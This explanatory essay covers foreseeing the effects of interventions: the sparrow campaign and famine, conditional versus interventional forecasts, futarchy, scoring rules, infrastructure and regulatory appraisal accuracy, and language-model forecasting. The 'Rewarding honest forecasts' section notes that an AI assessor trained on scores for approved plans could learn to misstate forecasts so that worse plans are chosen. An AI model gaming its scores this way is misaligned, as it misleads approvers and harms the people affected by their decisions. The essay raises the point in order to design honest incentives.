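In 1958, the Chinese government launched a campaign to exterminate rats, flies, mosquitoes and sparrows. Farmers had complained that sparrows ate their grain. But sparrows also eat crop-damaging insects and feed them to their young. The campaign nearly wiped out China's sparrows within two years, and the Great Famine of 1959–1961 killed tens of millions of people.

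*Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the newest estimate of how much the Four Pests campaign contributed to China's Great Famine. Official figures for dead sparrows and harvests are unreliable because local officials had reasons to exaggerate both. The paper instead estimates how well each county's environment suited sparrows and takes harvests from local histories. Local elites, who lacked the officials' incentives, compiled these histories (VoxDev, *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine*, 2026). The paper then compares more and less suitable counties before and after 1958. For each standard deviation increase in suitability, rice output fell by an extra 5.3% and wheat output by an extra 8.7%.

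When the estimates are scaled up to the whole country, the loss of sparrows accounts for 19.6% of the crop output lost in the famine and 1.95 million deaths, or 6.5% of the total. The scaling assumes that losses caused by the sparrows' absence rise in proportion to a county's suitability for sparrows and are zero where there is no suitable habitat. The death estimate is less certain than the crop estimate. Deaths clearly rose more in counties more suitable for sparrows in 1960, but the main measure shows no clear difference for 1958–1961 as a whole.

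The deaths also depended on how people responded. Farmers in the affected counties planted more sweet potatoes, which suffer less from locusts because they grow underground. The state raised its grain quotas in the same counties, probably because it expected larger harvests without sparrows, and did not correct this until 1961. Frank and colleagues think the loss of sparrows would probably not have caused all these deaths without the grain quotas.

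Ignorance in Merton's sense does not explain the campaign against sparrows well. Many scientists opposed it, and the biologist Zhu Xi reminded Mao Zedong that Frederick the Great had tried to eliminate Prussia's sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import new birds. Mao went ahead and stopped the killing only in 1960, after insects had spread widely and scientists had protested again.

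### Do complex systems defeat foresight?

Frank and colleagues conclude that it is hard to foresee the consequences of a large intervention accurately without trial and error. Their own case supports a narrower claim, that the size of the consequences is harder to foresee than their direction. Zhu predicted the direction of the effect and its mechanism, but the number of deaths also depended on the grain quotas, which the state raised, probably because it expected the campaign to succeed. The planners on Macquarie Island also got the direction right and the size wrong. Two famous cases are weak evidence about foresight in general, because somebody objects to almost every large plan and people remember the warnings that came true. A fair test would also count the warnings that proved wrong.

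The economist Albert Hirschman examined such warnings in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) and identified three arguments that opponents of reform had used repeatedly since the French Revolution. "Perversity" is the claim that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve, "futility" that it will change nothing, and "jeopardy" that it will endanger an earlier achievement. It is hard to argue both perversity and futility, since the first assumes that society reacts strongly to reform and the second that it hardly reacts at all.

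Hirschman accepted that reforms sometimes backfire, but doubted that they do so as often as opponents claim. Many side effects cancel only part of a benefit. If seat belts saved 100 lives but led to faster driving that killed 20 people, the net effect would still be 80 lives saved. Someone who predicts that a plan will backfire therefore needs to name a mechanism and estimate the size of its effect. Hirschman also argued that governments usually act in repeated small steps, so they have a good chance to notice and correct perverse effects. That argument is less reassuring when a plan is carried out everywhere at once, as the sparrow campaign was.

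Sometimes approvers know about a harm and accept it. In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh reports that the makers of China's one-child policy expected it to produce a shortage of girls, because many families wanted a son. They adopted the policy anyway and barred scholars from studying the problem. By 2010, there were 118 newborn boys for every 100 girls. In *Papers on the War* (1972), the former US defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg argues that successive presidents escalated the Vietnam War because the alternatives looked worse in the short run, although advisers had told them in detail how escalation was likely to turn out. A more accurate forecast would probably have changed little in either case. Requiring approvers to record which predicted harms they accept, and why, would at least make it harder to call those harms unforeseen afterwards.

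## Predicting what a plan would cause

The studies of Macquarie Island and the sparrow campaign had to separate one cause from others that acted at the same time. An assessor has to do this before anything has happened, and can easily forecast the wrong quantity. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) distinguishes three such quantities. Let Y be an outcome, such as an organisation failing within a year, and let X be the organisation's adoption of a plan.

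- P(Y) is the probability that the organisation fails, with no information about the plan.
- P(Y | X) is the probability that it fails given that it adopted the plan. This is a conditional forecast.
- P(Y | do(X)) is the probability that it would fail if someone stepped in and made it adopt the plan. This is an interventional forecast.

Approving a plan is an intervention, so the approver needs an interventional forecast, which predicts what the plan would cause. In an invented example, 100 healthy and 100 troubled organisations each decide whether to adopt a plan.

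| | Adopted | Of these, failed | Did not adopt | Of these, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| Troubled | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Total | 100 | 34 (34%) | 100 | 28 (28%) |

P(Y) is 31%, since 62 of the 200 organisations failed. Failure was more common with the plan (34%) than without it (28%), although the plan lowered the failure rate among both healthy and troubled organisations. This happened because troubled organisations were more likely to try the plan. Imposing it on all 200 would lead to 10 failures among the healthy and 40 among the troubled, or 25% overall. Withholding it from all of them would lead to 20 and 60, or 40%. An approver who compared 34% with 28% would reject a plan that prevents 30 failures.

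The correction works only if the forecaster knows which organisations were in trouble before they chose, and if nothing else affects both the choice and the outcome. If nobody recorded which ones were in trouble, more data of the same kind won't help. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, gives vitamin D as a real example. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death a little, if at all.

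### Forecasting models that report associations

Time series foundation models are neural networks that can forecast a new series of numbers without further training. Several recent ones also accept planned future values of a control variable, such as a price. Users can run the model with two different prices and mistake the difference between the forecasts for the effect of the price change.

In *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, Bai (2026) tested four of these models and set the criteria for judging them in advance. Bai generated artificial histories in which raising a control by one unit raised the outcome by one unit, while a third variable influenced both. In a second set, the third variable did not influence the control, as in a randomised experiment. Each model then predicted the effect of raising the control. The true effect was the same in both sets, so any gap between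 a model's predictions showed how much of the third variable's influence it had attributed to the control.

When the third variable was hidden, the average gap ranged from 0.57 for TabPFN-TS to 0.95 for TimesFM-2.5, compared with a true effect of 1. In another test, the control had no effect, but the models' forecasts still showed effects of 0.44 to 0.72 with the confounded histories and none with the randomised ones.

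No method can recover the right answer from data that lack the third variable, so Bai also supplied that variable's past and future values. Ordinary regression then closed the gap completely, but 58% of Chronos-2's gap remained, as did 88–107% of the other three models' gaps. At least two of the models contained the necessary information but did not use it properly in their forecasts. A simple classifier could detect from their internal states, with 94–96% accuracy, whether a history was randomised.

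General forecasting accuracy is a poor guide to how well a method predicts the effects of an intervention. On a separate benchmark of 12,150 simulated cases, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 predicted the level of the outcome better than any other method that lacked access to the true answer. But Chronos-2 got the direction of the intervention's effect right in 68% of cases and TiRex-2 in 67%, compared with 77% for a simple regression with no correction for confounding.

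A few minutes of extra training on 3,000 artificial series with randomised controls helped. Bai's best recipe cut Chronos-2's gap by 52–61% and increased its ordinary forecasting error by only 1–3%. The extra training helped less on real equipment. In a wind tunnel, the original models predicted 20–50% of the true effect of an intake setting on air pressure, and the retrained model predicted 42–56%.

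Plans also often propose something nobody has tried, which is hard to forecast even without confounding. *WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) contains 37,665 forecasting tasks built from simulations of data centres, power grids, roads and water networks. Skill is the improvement over repeating the last observed value. The models' skill was 48–85% when the future event repeated settings from the history, but fell to between −7% and 50% when the event went beyond the range of those settings. Language models did best overall.

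### Forecasts for plans that nobody carries out

Suppose an assessor predicts that the hospital merger would wrongly delete 500 records, and the manager rejects the plan. Nobody will find out whether the forecast was right. If the assessor had predicted five wrongful deletions and the manager had approved the plan, staff could have checked the forecast by counting the missing records on Monday.

An assessor's track record therefore covers only the plans that went ahead. For example, an assessor might give 50 plans a 10% chance of serious harm and another 50 a 60% chance, and the approver might accept only the first 50. If five of those cause serious harm, the assessor will look perfectly calibrated, even if the true risk of the rejected plans was also 10%. Outcomes will eventually reveal that an assessor understates risks, but not that an assessor overstates them enough to get plans rejected.

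Even after approving a plan, the approver can check only half of the comparison. If she imposes the plan on all 200 organisations in the earlier example, she can check the forecast that 25% will fail with the plan, but not the forecast that 40% would fail without it.

Lee and colleagues get around this by using a world they can run twice. They copy a saved game of Freeciv, a strategy game about competing civilisations, and change one thing in the copy, such as a civilisation's form of government. They then run the copy forward and score forecasts for the changed world as well. Lee and colleagues warn that forecasting skill in the game may not carry over to worlds where opponents adapt as people do, because Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules.

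### Betting on policies

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed letting betting markets choose policies, a system he calls futarchy. In the version described in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2007), elected representatives define a measure of national welfare. Each proposed policy has two markets, where speculators trade assets that pay out in proportion to that measure. The first market cancels its trades unless the government adopts the policy, and the second cancels them if it does. If the price is clearly higher in the first market, the policy becomes law.

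Betting markets are appealing because anyone who knows better than the market can profit by correcting it. Hanson points out that they predicted the results of US presidential elections more closely than major opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. He also suggests a market for companies, in which traders price a company's stock on the condition that the board dismisses the chief executive.

Dynomight objects that these prices estimate P(Y | X), but decision-makers need P(Y | do(X)). Suppose traders think a new chief executive would be slightly better, but have heard a rumour that the head of the board wants to ruin the current chief executive. Dismissing the chief executive would suggest that the rumour is true and that the head of the board may harm the company in other ways. The stock price conditional on dismissal could then be low even though the dismissal would help.

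The same problem can arise without a market. If the hospital's manager asks an assessor "What will happen if I approve this merger?", the assessor may assume that she would approve it only after checking the backups, and so predict little harm. If she then takes the forecast as evidence that the merger is safe and skips the check, the forecast no longer applies.

Even when market prices determine the decision, the option with the higher price may not be the better one. In one of Dynomight's examples, traders bet on two coins. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price when trading closes, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. A is the better choice, but a contract on B may be worth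 more if the truth about B could come out before trading closes. Buyers of B would then win if it always lands heads, and get their money back if it always lands tails, because its price would collapse and the organiser would flip A instead.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, ran this market and arranged to reveal coin B's nature 24 hours before the market closed. B's price soon rose to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. But the Manifold newsletter calls the example contrived, since real policies rarely come with exact odds and a scheduled time for revealing the truth.

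In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that such prices are biased, but argues that the bias arises only when new information appears after traders set prices and before someone decides. He proposes announcing the decision time in advance, deciding immediately after the prices form, and letting people with inside information trade. If the time is uncertain, he would hold a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options. This seems a good answer if the approver can commit to following the price, but it helps less if she still uses her own judgement and knows things the traders don't.

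Randomising some decisions also deals with that problem. Hanson's post *Decision Selection Bias* quotes a version from his earlier work in which the decision-maker rolls two dice. If both show a one, a coin toss decides whether to change the policy, and only prices conditional on a double one count. Since the coin toss does not depend on what anyone knows, the choice reveals nothing and the conditional forecast equals the interventional one. But the coin would settle one decision in 36, and it would pick the worse option in half of those.

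Hanson also suggests a less wasteful scheme: randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that the market would have accepted. A reader replied that the prices would have to be conditional on the rejection being random, which seems right. If the market favours 20 of 100 proposals and one of those is randomly rejected, only one of the 81 rejections is random. The scheme also never tries plans that looked bad, so their results would still be missing from an assessor's track record.

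### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Merton noted that a prediction can defeat itself by changing what people do. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, treat this mathematically. A forecast F is correct, or self-consistent, if it still matches the probabilities that result from announcing it:

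F = P(Y | do(F))

Sometimes every possible forecast becomes wrong once people act on it. Let F be the announced probability of a large Covid-19 outbreak. Suppose the government orders social distancing if F is above 50%, which prevents the outbreak, and otherwise does nothing, so the outbreak happens. The true probability is then zero for any forecast above 50% and 100% for any other forecast, so every forecast is wrong. This happens because the government's response changes abruptly at 50%. If the probability of an outbreak instead fell smoothly as 1 − F, a forecast of 50% would remain correct.

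A plan can also have more than one self-consistent forecast. If staff give up on projects that they expect to fail and work hard on the rest, whichever outcome the assessor forecasts, failure or success, could come true. The assessor then can't choose between the two forecasts on accuracy alone.

Conditional forecasts can solve the Covid problem. "With distancing there will be no outbreak, and without it there will be one" remains correct whatever the government does. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast exists if the forecast can affect the outcome only through the condition and no hidden factor influences both. For the hospital, "if the manager approves the merger" may be too simple a condition, because receptionists who read a forecast of jammed phones might come in early on Monday. The assessor would then need separate forecasts with and without the extra staff.

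### Rewarding honest forecasts

Even when a correct forecast exists, an assessor may score better by reporting a false one. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If two plans have a 50% and a 25% chance of success, and the approver picks the one with the higher forecast, an honest assessor can expect a score of 0.25. If the assessor falsely gives the better plan a 20% chance, the approver picks the worse plan, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score improves to 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie because the better plan is never carried out. Training an AI assessor on its scores for approved plans could reward the same behaviour.

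Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule of this kind guarantees honesty when there are no limits on how the approver may respond to forecasts. One of their two solutions is to pay the assessor according to how well the chosen plan turns out. If the approver always picks the plan with the best forecast, an honest forecast then earns the most, but any false forecast that leads to the same choice earns just as much. Adding a small bonus for accuracy can make the forecast for the chosen plan honest too, but not the forecasts for the plans that the approver rejects.

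The other solution is to remove the part of the score that no forecaster could avoid. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected Brier score is

(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

In the example, both 0.25 and 0.19 come entirely from the second term. Subtracting it leaves zero in both cases, so the assessor gains nothing by lying. But *p* is unknown, and the method for estimating the corrected score needs at least two outcomes for each option, which the hospital can't provide because it will merge its databases only once.

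Random decisions would help here too. If every plan has a known chance of being carried out and each score is divided by that chance, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, even about plans that the approver would normally reject. The score for a plan with a one in 100 chance of going ahead would be multiplied by 100. However, the approver would have to be willing to carry out some plans that she expected to do harm.

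## How accurate past appraisals of projects, regulations and policies have been

For decades, governments and companies have assessed complex plans in advance, and researchers have compared thousands of their forecasts with what happened. These comparisons are the best long-run evidence on assessment before approval. Nearly all of them cover plans that went ahead, so they provide little information about rejected plans.

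### Large building projects

The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has collected the largest body of data. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), he and two colleagues compared the inflation-adjusted final costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates available when governments decided to build them. Almost nine in ten projects cost more than estimated. Final costs averaged 28% above the estimates, with larger overruns for rail (45%) than for roads (20%).

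*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), by Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester, compares benefits as well as costs with their forecasts. The sample is 2,062 public projects of eight types in 104 countries, with data from 1927 to 2013, according to Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021). ENR's *Study*, a construction trade press article, reports average cost overruns from 24% for highways to 85% for dams. Benefit forecasts were fairly accurate for roads, bridges, buildings and power plants, but benefits fell short of forecasts by an average of 34% for rail and 58% for bus rapid transit. For most types, few projects had data on benefits.

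Few projects succeed on cost, schedule and benefits together. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner report on a database of more than 16,000 projects, including types that rarely overrun, such as solar farms. About 48% kept to their budget, 8.5% kept to both budget and schedule, and 0.5% kept to both and delivered the promised benefits.

*What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) argues that errors in cost and benefit forecasts usually reinforce each other, because optimistic planners underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. If a railway is expected to cost $100 million and bring benefits of $150 million, a 40% cost overrun and a 34% benefit shortfall would mean that it costs $140 million and brings $99 million. Hirschman had suggested in the 1960s that planners underestimate benefits as well as costs, so the two errors might cancel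 out. According to ENR, unexpected benefits did more than make up for the overrun in about a fifth of cases. Denmark's Great Belt bridge, for example, produced 90% more benefits than forecast, while its cost overrun was about half that percentage.

Averages can also hide the worst cases. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier (2011) found an average cost overrun of 27% in 1,471 IT projects, but one project in six overran by about 200%, which implies that the rest finished slightly under budget on average. A hospital manager who added 27% to the estimated cost of merging two databases would probably budget too much if the project went normally and far too little if it went badly.

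### Optimism, deception or changed plans

*Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) summarises Flyvbjerg's two explanations for these errors. One is optimism bias, where planners sincerely expect things to go better than experience justifies. The other is strategic misrepresentation, where they knowingly understate costs and overstate benefits to get a project approved. According to the biographer Robert Caro, Robert Moses, who ran New York's public works for decades, routinely understated costs in this way. Moses won approval with a very low estimate, started building, and then asked for several times as much from legislators who were too embarrassed to stop.

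Optimism and deception predict the same overruns, so cost data alone can't easily show which is responsible. The 2002 paper argued for deception because overruns had not shrunk in 70 years, although honest forecasters should have learned from their mistakes. This is some evidence of deception, but a planner who works on three railways in a career has few chances to learn. Overruns can also arise without optimism or deception, because approvers tend to select plans with underestimated costs.

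The construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui disputed the whole account in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018). They objected that the 258 projects were not a representative sample and that the baseline was too early. Plans develop after the decision to build, they argued, so comparing the final cost with an early estimate counts every later change as an error. Love had earlier studied 276 Australian construction and engineering projects and found an average overrun of only 12%, measured from the award of the contract.

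Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018). They defended measuring overruns from the decision to build, accused their critics of mixing baselines and removing outliers, and argued that planners overlook later changes in scope because of the same biases.

Flyvbjerg's baseline is more useful to an approver, who needs to know how much the estimate in front of her is likely to change. But it does not explain why the estimate changes. If a city decides halfway through a project to build a larger station, the original estimate for the smaller one may have been accurate.

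### Forecasting from similar plans

Reference class forecasting is meant to correct a biased estimate without first establishing what caused the bias. The assessor sets aside the details of the plan and looks at how similar plans turned out. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric project, works through an example:

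1. Choose a reference class. The report uses past hydroelectric projects from several countries, because Canadian overruns did not differ significantly from the rest.
2. Sort the overruns from smallest to largest. In 52% of the projects, the overrun was 40% or less. In about 80%, it was 100% or less.
3. Decide how much risk of exceeding the budget is acceptable, and read off the necessary increase, or "uplift". For a 20% risk, the uplift is 104%.

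If planners estimate that a new dam will cost $1 billion, the approver would need to budget about $1.4 billion for roughly even odds of staying within the budget, and $2.04 billion for an 80% chance. The uplift, or percentage added to the estimate, varies widely between types of project. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) gives British uplifts of 15% for roads and 40% for rail at a 50% risk of an overrun, and 45% for roads and 68% for rail at a 10% risk. The budget can therefore depend heavily on how a project is classified, which is difficult for a project like a tramway along an existing street, because it is a railway but much of the work is roadworks.

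The method in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) has five steps and allows the plan's details some influence. The assessor makes an intuitive estimate and then moves it towards the average of the class, depending on how well such estimates have predicted results in the past. With *r* as the correlation between past estimates and results,

corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

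Suppose similar projects cost $7 billion on average, the planners expect $4 billion, and *r* is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7), or $5.2 billion. If past estimates had no predictive value, *r* would be zero and the assessor would use the average.

There is less evidence that reference class forecasting works in practice than its popularity suggests. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) tested it on 18 road projects, calculating the uplifts for each project from the other 17. The uplift for a 50% risk would have prevented an overrun in 9 of the 18 cases, and the uplift for a 20% risk in 14. The report treats this as confirmation, but almost any 18 numbers would give the same result. The median of the other 17 is always higher than each of the nine smallest overruns and lower than each of the nine largest, so the first uplift must be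 enough in exactly nine cases. For the same reason, the second must be enough in about 14. The test doesn't show whether future roads will resemble past ones.

In *Practical application and empirical evaluation of reference class forecasting for project management* (2016), Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke used data from real projects and found that reference class forecasting predicted both cost and duration better than common alternatives, including simulations built from estimates for each task. The method was first used in practice in 2004, when consultants applied it to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh and raised the base estimate from £255 million to £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget. The tram that opened in 2014 covers most of that route but not the last section, to Newbridge, so its final cost can't be compared directly with the forecast.

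Even a good uplift covers only quantities recorded for past projects. The manager might find out what past mergers of hospital databases cost, but probably not how many allergy notes they deleted. Adding an uplift to the budget may also weaken the pressure to control costs, and planners who expect one can lower their first estimate to offset it.

### Regulations

Agencies tend to overestimate what regulations will cost. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared agencies' predictions for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety, with later estimates of their actual cost. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only three.

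*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) is an earlier version that covers 25 rules and breaks down the errors. It counts a prediction as accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it or inside the agency's stated range.

| Predicted quantity | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
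| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

The two US federal agencies in the sample overestimated unit costs about as often as they underestimated them. They overestimated total costs because the rules achieved less than the agencies expected, sometimes because there was less to clean up and sometimes because firms did not comply. A rule on coke ovens cost industry far less than predicted, mainly because many firms failed to follow it. Such noncompliance also makes a rule's benefits smaller than predicted.

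Other overestimates reflected better results than expected. Analysts expected the equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from power station smoke to capture 80–85% of the gas, but it typically captured about 95%. Agencies also overestimated unit costs for seven of the eight rules that used market incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, to reward firms for finding cheaper methods. Officials limiting a toxic chemical in cattle estimated that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers took steps to avoid this and destroyed three.

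The rulemaking process also biases cost estimates upward. Agencies often soften a rule shortly before issuing it without updating the cost estimate, and some laws encourage them to estimate the maximum cost instead of the likely one.

Harrington and colleagues also point to a difference in incentives. A public agency and its building contractors both want a project to grow, and neither wants attention drawn to rising costs. Regulated firms usually want less regulation, so they complain loudly when an agency's estimate is too low. This suggests that an approver should ask who supplied a forecast and what they stand to gain, because that may indicate whether the forecast is too high or too low. Their sample is not random, however, because it includes only rules whose actual costs someone had studied in detail. Market-based rules make up about a third of the sample but only a tiny share of all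 regulation.

Later reviews mostly agree that predicted costs were too high. In each of the ten surveys of past rules covered by one compilation, most of the cost predictions were overestimates. Benefits are more disputed. In *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), the US Office of Management and Budget examined 47 federal rules and found that agencies had overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs for 22, underestimated it for 14 and got it about right for 11. Harrington did the same for 61 rules in 2006 and found no clear bias in the ratio. If an agency overestimates costs and benefits by a similar proportion, its decision may still be right.

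### Environmental impact statements

Audits of environmental impact statements come closest to testing whether assessors foresee side effects. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) examined 865 predictions from 28 British projects through site visits, interviews and documents. The auditors could not check 377 of them (44%), mainly because the predictions were vague, the data did not exist or the effect depended on time. They judged 79% of the other 488 accurate or nearly accurate, but this confirmed only 44% of all the predictions.

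Auditors in the 1980s checked 239 forecasts from 29 American environmental impact statements. They found few clearly wrong, but only 30% were close to the actual result without qualification. Almost as many passed mainly because they were too vague to be proved wrong. A forecast that a road will have "some effect on local wildlife", for example, is hard to refute and gives an approver almost no useful information.

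Ralf Buckley's *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (1991) covers only numerical, testable predictions and puts their average accuracy at 44%, where 100% is a perfect match. Predictions were less accurate when the impact was worse than predicted (33% on average) than when it was not (53%).

The British auditors found only six impacts that nobody had predicted, and the American auditors also found few. This is encouraging, but auditors can miss an effect for the same reasons as the original assessors, and both audits could have missed slow or distant effects like those on Macquarie Island. Predicting the right kind of effect may be useful even when the predicted size is wrong. Managers of six projects in Western Australia acted on the issues identified in the assessments whether or not the predictions were accurate. Some of their actions prevented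 the predicted impact, so an audit would count a useful warning as a failed forecast.

### Policies and behavioural interventions

Randomised trials provide a cleaner test, because they measure what an intervention caused. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) covers 126 trials by two American "nudge units", which try to change behaviour through small changes in communication, such as a simpler letter or a reminder, without changing people's options or costs. The trials involved more than 23 million people, and the units recorded every trial, including the failures. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the organisation wanted by 1.4 percentage points, from about 17%.

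The median forecast from a group of researchers and practitioners was 4 points, 2.6 points above the actual average effect of 1.4. A guess that nudges do nothing would have been closer. Experienced nudge practitioners did much better, with a median forecast of 1.95 points. But they predicted only 3.3 points for nudges in academic journals, where the average reported effect was 8.7. Each group apparently relied on the trials it knew best.

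Journal articles were a misleading basis for forecasting the results of the government trials, because researchers seldom publish studies of nudges that had no effect. In the 2022 version of their paper, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between the effects reported in journals and those measured by nudge units to this selective publication. An assessor who bases a forecast on published successes would be misled in the same way.

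Choosing between similar interventions is harder still. DellaVigna and Linos also had people predict the effects of 14 individual nudges. The median forecasts correlated positively with the results, but the correlation could have been due to chance. For *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), the behavioural scientist Katy Milkman and colleagues gave 61,293 members of an American gym chain one of 54 programmes to encourage exercise, or none. Professors, practitioners and members of the public predicted how much each programme would increase gym visits. Their forecasts had practically no correlation with the results and were about nine times too high. The best programme offered a small reward for returning after a missed workout.

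Forecasts do better across a wider range of studies. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts from a website where researchers invite predictions of their own results. The forecasts covered 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters again overestimated the effects, but the average forecast predicted well which effects would be larger. This is consistent with the gym study, because gym programmes with similar aims and budgets are likely to have similar effects, and chance variation can easily hide the differences. The effects of a cash grant and a reminder letter differ much more.

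Academics were slightly more accurate than other forecasters, but experts in a study's own field were no better than other academics. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which hosts the forecasts, recommends averaging even a small group of them, moving the average towards realistic past results, and giving more weight to people with good records. These steps take little effort and would improve a human assessor's forecast. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) finds that language models can also make useful forecasts of such effects. Forecasters may remain too optimistic even after a disappointing pilot. In an experiment on a programme to make politicians more responsive, those who knew that a pilot had found no effect still expected too much from the full trial.

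### Which quantities people predicted well

Forecasts were most accurate for quantities that depended little on people changing their behaviour. Federal agencies estimated the cost of removing a unit of pollution with little bias, and forecasts of what power plants and buildings would deliver were about right on average. The large errors were in forecasts of rail passenger numbers, firms' compliance with rules, and gym visits, which all depend on what people choose to do. Construction costs are the main exception, since planners have underestimated them for generations despite having many past projects to learn from.

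Forecasts can be accurate on average but unreliable individually. In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), Flyvbjerg and colleagues found little overall bias in traffic forecasts for roads, but half of the forecasts were wrong by more than 20%. An approver funding hundreds of roads can rely on the average because many of the errors will cancel out, but a hospital manager approving a single merger can't.

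Assessors have also been better at identifying the kinds of effect a plan would have than at estimating their size. For the hospital, an experienced assessor could probably identify lost records and jammed phones as possible effects, and could estimate the cost of answering a call fairly well. It is much harder to predict how many patients will call on Monday morning, which determines whether the phones jam.

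## How well language models predict the results of interventions

Human forecasters overestimated what behavioural programmes would achieve and could hardly tell which of several similar ones would work best. Language models can make the same kind of forecast in minutes for any plan someone can describe in words. The best AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters on general questions about the future, but those questions are seldom about what an action would cause.

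### Parity with superforecasters

ForecastBench compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with an exceptionally accurate record. Its "dataset questions" come from regularly updated figures such as share prices, and its "market questions" from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

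The test for a difference gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, so the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were 0.14 to 0.16, which is weaker support for parity.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is reasonable. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although discussion and updating are essential to their usual method. ForecastBench extrapolates statistically from those forecasts to today's questions, and the institute acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time.

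A competition with current human forecasts gives a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the summer 2026 competition, they still took the top four places in the individual ranking.

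Good Judgment also objects that AI systems may simply copy market prices. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. This matters for judging plans because there are no prediction markets on decisions such as whether a hospital should merge its databases.

Ordinary forecasting questions also differ from interventional ones. A forecaster can do well on "Will the hospital's phone lines jam next week?" by knowing how often they usually jam, but the manager needs to know how an intervention would change that risk. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI forecasters equal to top humans on ordinary questions but lists even conditional forecasts as an open challenge. His example is how a Democratic election victory would affect the chances of a stock market crash.

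### Hiding the intervention from the forecaster

Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, measured how much of a model's accuracy depends on knowing the intervention. In a clinical trial, the effect is the difference between two groups. If 40% of patients recover with a drug and 25% with a placebo, for example, the effect is 15 percentage points. Koyun had models predict 878 such differences from 655 trials, first with the trial's registered description and then with everything that identified the drug removed. The "interventional skill" is

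1 − (mean squared error with the drug shown) / (mean squared error with the drug hidden)

With the full description, Claude Sonnet 5 had 57% less squared error than a forecast that always gave the average effect. With the drug hidden, it still had 46% less, so most of its apparent accuracy came from knowing the disease, the outcome measure and the type of comparison. Knowing the drug reduced the remaining error by only a fifth, which is an interventional skill of 0.20. Two weaker language models scored about 0.08, barely distinguishable from zero. A conventional machine learning model trained on past trials scored −0.12, meaning it predicted worse with the drug information than without it.

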